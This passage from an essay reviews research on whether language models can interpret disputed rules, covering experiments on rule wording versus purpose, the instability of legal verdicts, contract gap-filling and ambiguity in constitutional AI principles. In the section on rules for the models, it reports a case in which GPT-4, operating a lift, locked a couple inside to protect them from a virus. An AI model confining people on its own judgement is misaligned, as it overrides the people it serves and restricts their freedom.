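Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, makes the most ambitious claim, that the obstacle lies in certain tasks and so no improvement in models will remove it. Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where people lack information, and equivocality, where they interpret the same information in conflicting ways. More data can reduce uncertainty but not equivocality, because people who disagree about what a rule is for don't lack information. Li concludes that AI cannot help when the difficulty is a conflict of interpretations.

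This conclusion does not follow. More data would not settle the dispute for human judges either. They argue about it instead, and a system that has learned from data might be able to do the same. Li supports the claim with social theory and examples but does not test it. Li argues more convincingly that some decisions require a particular person to take legal or professional responsibility for them. A society could reasonably deny a machine authority for this reason, even if the machine judged just as well.

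Hildebrandt doubts the ability itself for a more direct reason. Judges live in the same world as the people they judge and rely on much background knowledge that nobody has written down. The park keeper knows without being told that a man having a heart attack cannot wait while she looks for the council's phone number. A computer has only traces of this world, in the form of data. Hildebrandt adds that an algorithm cannot train on future data. A judge can't either, but Hildebrandt thinks language allows people to imagine the future as well as predict it.

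She presented this argument in October 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Language models have since been trained on an enormous amount of text, including descriptions of emergencies and how people behave in them. How much of the shared background is available in text is an open question that experiments can help to answer. Experiments are less likely to settle whether judging requires living in the world or only knowing a lot about it.

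One reply is that a network may acquire a skill that learning theory does not describe. Networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of counting days of the week) use circles and cosine waves to carry out a general procedure, though neither appears in any generalisation bound. McBride argues that machine learning systems have nothing to do with legal reasoning because they learn statistical patterns from their data. Modular addition shows that a system trained this way can learn more than superficial patterns, although adding days of the week is very different from weighing reasons.

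Language models are also trained on the reasons for verdicts, since published judgments include the majority's reasons and often those of the judges who disagreed. A model predicting the next sentence of a dissenting opinion would do better if it could follow the argument. But it might also do fairly well by imitating the style, so this is only a reason to think that it could learn to follow legal arguments.

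The arguments so far do not rule out a learned system that can judge. But training a system on past decisions does not guarantee that it can, even if it predicts them all correctly. If every ambulance the keeper admitted had flashing lights, a network could match all her decisions by responding to the lights rather than the emergency.

Researchers can look for this fault without an answer key by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the system's answer changes. Judges who disagree about whether to admit the ambulance will still agree that its colour is irrelevant and that it matters whether there is a patient.

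## How language models apply rules whose meaning is disputed

Psychologists use small changes of this kind to study how people apply rules, and researchers have now tried them on language models. Some report that the models respond to the same details as people. Others report that a model's reading of a legal text can change when somebody rewords the question or asks it again.

### No dogs permitted

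*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments with 13 models. The cases come in sets of four that separate the words of a rule from its purpose. In one set, a restaurant owner puts up a sign saying "No Dogs Permitted" because unruly pets have been disturbing customers.

| Who enters the restaurant | Against the words? | Against the purpose? |
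|---|---|---|
| Joe, with his unruly dog | yes | yes |
| Derek, who is blind, with a well-trained guide dog | yes | no |
| Bill, with his naughty monkey | no | yes |
| Steve, meeting colleagues for dinner | no | no |

Joe and Steve are clear cases. Someone who considered only the rule's wording would say that Derek broke it and Bill did not, while someone who considered only its purpose would say the opposite. The other three rules banned shoes indoors, shooting wild animals, and vehicles in the park. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

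These stories were already on the internet, along with the results of earlier experiments on people, so a model might have memorised the answers. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set, in which Louis, who is disabled, brings a service dog and Paula brings a squawking parrot. The training data of the four models in the first experiment (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) ended in May 2024 or earlier, before the new stories existed. The researchers also recruited people for comparison and kept the ratings of 115 of them. Each person and each model run (240 per model) rated all 16 cases in either the old set or the new one.

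Both the words of the rule and its purpose affected the verdicts of the people and of all four models, in the old stories and the new. The researchers had expected people to treat the two sets alike, but people gave slightly less weight to the words in the new stories. Going against the words raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new. All four models showed a larger shift in the same direction. Nobody knows what about the new stories causes the shift. The models' shift is good evidence against memorisation, because nobody had yet measured such a shift for them to memorise.

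The new stories still closely resemble the old ones, with a service dog in place of a guide dog and a parrot in place of a monkey. A robot dog that barks at customers would be a harder test of whether a model can extend the rule to something unforeseen.

In the second experiment, Nunes and colleagues used four newer and cheaper models, varied the background instructions in four ways, and reversed the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement. These changes affected the ratings a little, but the rule's words and purpose still influenced them in every version. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was never below 0.775, and half the correlations were above 0.9.

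### One model and many people

The models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings for a given case averaged 1.16 for people, 0.57 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and about 0.70 for the other two models, whose differences from people were not statistically significant. The models varied less even though the researchers had adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to match the human spread as closely as possible.

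Running one model 240 times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly than like asking 240 people. One person's answers would not vary much either, so the low spread in the model's answers is not evidence that it judges badly. The low spread matters when one model replaces many judges, because the decisions may then no longer reflect the minority's view.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the grades that three trained examiners and 26 language models gave to the same 15 essay answers for the Thai bar exam. The examiners and the models agreed where the regulations specified how to grade. On points the regulations did not cover, the examiners split two to one between readings that were each internally consistent. On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 models gave grades in or near the majority's range, and no model consistently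 gave the minority's grades. A developer who selects the model that agrees best with a human panel will build the majority's reading into the system.

### Hurrying and reflecting

In an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Violating a rule's wording raised the proportion who found a violation by 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Going against its purpose raised that proportion by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group.

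Nunes and colleagues gave the models similar instructions, such as a reminder that they had only four seconds. A model that answers with a single digit does the same amount of computation regardless of the stated time limit. They therefore expected a model that had mastered the idea of a rule to ignore the reminder, and a model that had memorised the human results to reproduce them.

Telling GPT-4o and Llama to hurry or reflect had no effect. In cases like Derek's, Gemini Pro, like people, found a violation more often when told to reflect (70%) than when told to hurry (54%). Claude 3 Opus shifted the same way in those cases, but in cases like Bill's it shifted the opposite way from people. Of the four newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash responded much as people do, while Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave the purpose more weight when told to reflect. Most of these effects appeared only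 with some background instructions.

Nunes and colleagues admit that the two models that showed the human pattern might have memorised it. The test is also harder to interpret than they suggest, because it isn't clear that a competent model should ignore the reminder. Some of the background instructions told the model that it was a participant in a study, and a model that played a hurried participant well would answer as a hurried person does.

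The last experiment varied the reasoning effort setting on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and ran each one 60 times at low, medium and high effort. Three showed no detectable change. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, found more violations at low effort, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the influence of the words fell by about an eighth between low and high effort. The researchers conclude that most models apply rules fluently, as people do, without working through a chain of inferences. But in a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out reasoning in only 3 of 24 responses at high effort, so the higher setting may often have made little difference to how much it reasoned.

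### Does a matching verdict show judgement?

These experiments provide some evidence of interpretive judgement, which means deciding for reasons. Under four rules, the verdicts changed with two features that most lawyers would consider relevant. A system that had only learned a fact about guide dogs would not produce this pattern.

The stories made the task easier than a real dispute, however, because they stated each rule's purpose. Fuller's example of the truck on a pedestal is difficult partly because people can disagree about what the park rule is for. The models also didn't have to answer an objection, or explain to Derek why the words should prevail. The researchers read some of the models' written reasoning and found that it mostly discussed the rule's wording and rarely mentioned its purpose, even in cases like Bill's. The sample was small, but it suggests that the written reasons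 were not always the ones that affected the verdict.

Agreement with an average also means less in a disputed case than in a clear one. An average rating of 4 for Bill could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half were certain he broke the rule and half were certain he didn't. A model that answers 4 matches the average either way, but its answer doesn't settle whether Bill broke the rule. Nunes and colleagues suggest that replacing human judges with models need not make such verdicts worse. Their results better support the more modest claim in their title, that models have a general grasp of what breaking a rule is.

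### The bath full of paint

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a legal text. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word "landscaping", which was at issue in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline in a family's back garden. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. Most critics have attacked the second assumption.

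*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 insurance disputes to test how language models apply rules whose meaning is disputed. In one of them, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, but GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that it did.

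The researchers asked 15 models about each of 138 disputes, using nine wordings. They asked, for example, whether John was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes", whether he was not covered, and whether the model disagreed with the statement that he was covered. A reader who understood the policy would reach the same verdict each time. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plainest question, so they were apparently not responding to the facts.

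This is a severe test. One wording asks whether you disagree that John is not covered, which the researchers admit is hard for people too, and the human participants did not have to answer all nine versions. GPT-4 was fully consistent on only five of the 138 disputes, but on 125 it gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings. The awkward wordings are only part of the problem, since the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble.

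A model may give different answers to the same question even when the wording is identical. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's model o1 summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. The researchers then asked each model 20 times which side should win, with the temperature at zero to remove as much randomness as possible.

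| Model | Cases in which the 20 answers were not all the same | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The instability of the model's answers is more worrying than their low agreement with the courts. The low agreement is not very damaging, because these cases had divided the judges and o1 had instructions to make both sides equally persuasive. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a judge in Virginia who lost his job for deciding a custody case by tossing a coin. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model found nothing unsound in either. The model had weighed the arguments differently the second time. Perhaps a reasonable judge could have decided these cases either way, but we expect her to settle on one view and be able to say why she rejected the other.

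In *Beyond Words*, a smaller study, Scher (2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In four of eight cases, the model and the court disagreed about whether a text was ambiguous. With so few cases, the long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the best match that Purushothama and colleagues found, which they describe as moderate, GPT-4's answers to the plainest question accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers, a correlation of about 0.77. Nunes and colleagues report almost exactly the same figure as the lowest correlation in the experiment they take as evidence of competence.

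Most of their correlations were higher, but the choice of cases explains at least part of the difference. Half of their cases were clear, like Joe's and Steve's, so any system that understood the stories would rate some very high and others very low, as people do. That agreement raises the correlation even if the system handles the hard cases badly. The insurance disputes include fewer clear cases.

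Nunes and colleagues also averaged over many runs, which can hide differences between runs. Suppose 70% of people think Derek broke the rule, and a model gives that answer in 14 of 20 runs. The model's average matches people's, but if it is run only once on Derek's case, it could give either answer. A model can therefore respond to the right considerations in general and still be unreliable in a particular case.

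The models also differ. The instability figures above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, many of them with little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because Judge Newsom had argued that a model learns ordinary meaning from its enormous training data. They also describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still did not match people's well. If that result holds for other recent models, the inconsistency was a limit of particular systems, but the poor match with people would need another explanation.

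A poor match with human judges' decisions is not always a fault in a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decision, but sympathy did not. If sympathy sways human judges in such a case, a model that ignores it will match them less well, but some people would say it follows the law more faithfully.

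### A question with a known answer

James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation*, which Grimmelmann summarises on The Laboratorium (2025), that experiments that use language models to interpret legal texts give brittle and arbitrary results. They add that no experiment could show that a model's interpretation was correct, because there is no independent record of what a legal text means.

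In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested predictions against terms that the parties to real contracts had negotiated. They hid one such term, typically one that stated what would happen if some event occurred. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing term would apply, then predicted what it said. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, while practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%.

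About two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and a third from the wording of the contract itself. When the hidden term was commercially normal, the models nearly always predicted it correctly. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60%, still higher than for any group of people. The predictions also changed when the researchers rewrote other parts of the contract.

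This is impressive, and it is evidence against the idea that models only repeat what is usual. But the task is to recover a decision that somebody had already made. If the council had written an exception for ambulances and the text had become illegible, a model might well work out what it said. It is harder to know how the rule applies if the council never thought about ambulances. Arbel and Hoffman argue that the rest of a contract often reveals what the parties would have agreed about matters they never considered. That is plausible for two companies with a long contract and a common interest in making the deal work, but less so for a five-word rule or a term the parties left vague because they disagreed. Arbel and Hoffman themselves exclude that last case.

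Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge must decide even when the law has a gap. They reviewed techniques such as looking up relevant documents and dividing the work between several models, but did not test any models. They concluded that these techniques help with narrow problems but do not solve those of discretion and justification, and they recommend starting with simple cases.

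### Rules for the models themselves

Developers also use written rules to shape how their models behave. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model compares two possible responses and judges which one better follows a principle chosen at random from a list. The developers then train on those judgements. Many of the principles are open-textured, so the training signal depends on how the judging model interprets them.

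*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After being told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

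To measure this kind of ambiguity, He and colleagues asked several interpreters whether a response complied with a rule. If a proportion $p$ of them say that it does, the disagreement is the entropy

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 if the interpreters all agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

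The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and had five open models apply them to real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

The first remedy, tested by He and colleagues, was to tell all five models to interpret the rule in the same way. They tried 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose, on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. For each rule, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. The size of the improvement varied widely. Many strategies helped with a rule against making assumptions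 about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, interpreted the rules, following each of the 12 strategies in turn. The table shows average disagreement on the same 5,000 conversations for another five rules.

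| Original rule: the response must… | Before | Revised rule: the response must… | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | 0.345 | not infringe them | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | not contain anything that violates it | 0.051 |
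| minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

These reductions, of between 72% and 95%, came from changing a few words. The first rule changed from discouraging torture to not promoting it. If somebody asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether the recipe discourages torture, but it plainly does not promote torture. Much of the improvement probably comes from ordinary conversations like this one. However, a response that discusses torture with complete indifference might break the original rule and satisfy the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, although a stricter reader might.

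Agreement is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. Models would almost never disagree about a rule that every response must contain at least one word, and five models that all made the same mistake would also agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule does what its author intended. One version of the method limits this risk by penalising large edits, but a small edit, such as adding "not", can change a rule a lot. Measuring disagreement helps identify rules that need attention, but somebody who knows what the rule is for still has to check the new wording.

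Developers have moved away from relying on short lists of principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, but leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement and explains the reasons behind its guidance. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by their source. Some of the rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users and business customers can change, and the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. Both companies use firm rules where a mistake would be worst and judgement where drafters could not foresee the cases. This compromise is common in law, where it has the same weakness that somebody must decide whether a case falls under the firm rule.

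### Working out which rule is in force

Many rules are not written down. A newcomer to an office has to learn from other people's reactions that they mind a missed meeting but not a late start. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to learn rules this way normative competence, and its results are much less encouraging than those from the restaurant.

In one experiment, a small language model joins two others that are discussing difficult exam questions. The group has a secret and pointless rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer's message breaks the rule, the others reply "No response" and do not share their reasoning. Following the rule therefore improves the newcomer's answers. The researchers invented 48 such rules so that the models could not know them from training.

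The newcomer did not reliably learn the rules from a record of the last ten discussions. It did better when the researchers added a component, sometimes running on a stronger model, to analyse the others' messages and edit the newcomer's to fit. When the researchers then gave the other members personal habits that the group did not enforce, the component copied these into the newcomer's messages too. In one case the real rule was to include a particular symbol, but the component inferred that every response needed that symbol, a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

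Copying everything is a sensible precaution if it has no drawback. The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of them, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback, but the models went on copying and often ran out of room for the answer, the rule or both. Accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half with the component that had worked best, which was based on Gemma 4 31B.

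The newcomer had only 4 billion parameters, and the stronger models could only edit what it wrote, so a leading model taking part directly might do better. The rules were also determinate, so applying them took no interpretive judgement. The difficulty was telling which features of other people's behaviour the rule was about. The restaurant stories included both the sign and its purpose, but a system that learns only from the park keeper's decisions is given neither.
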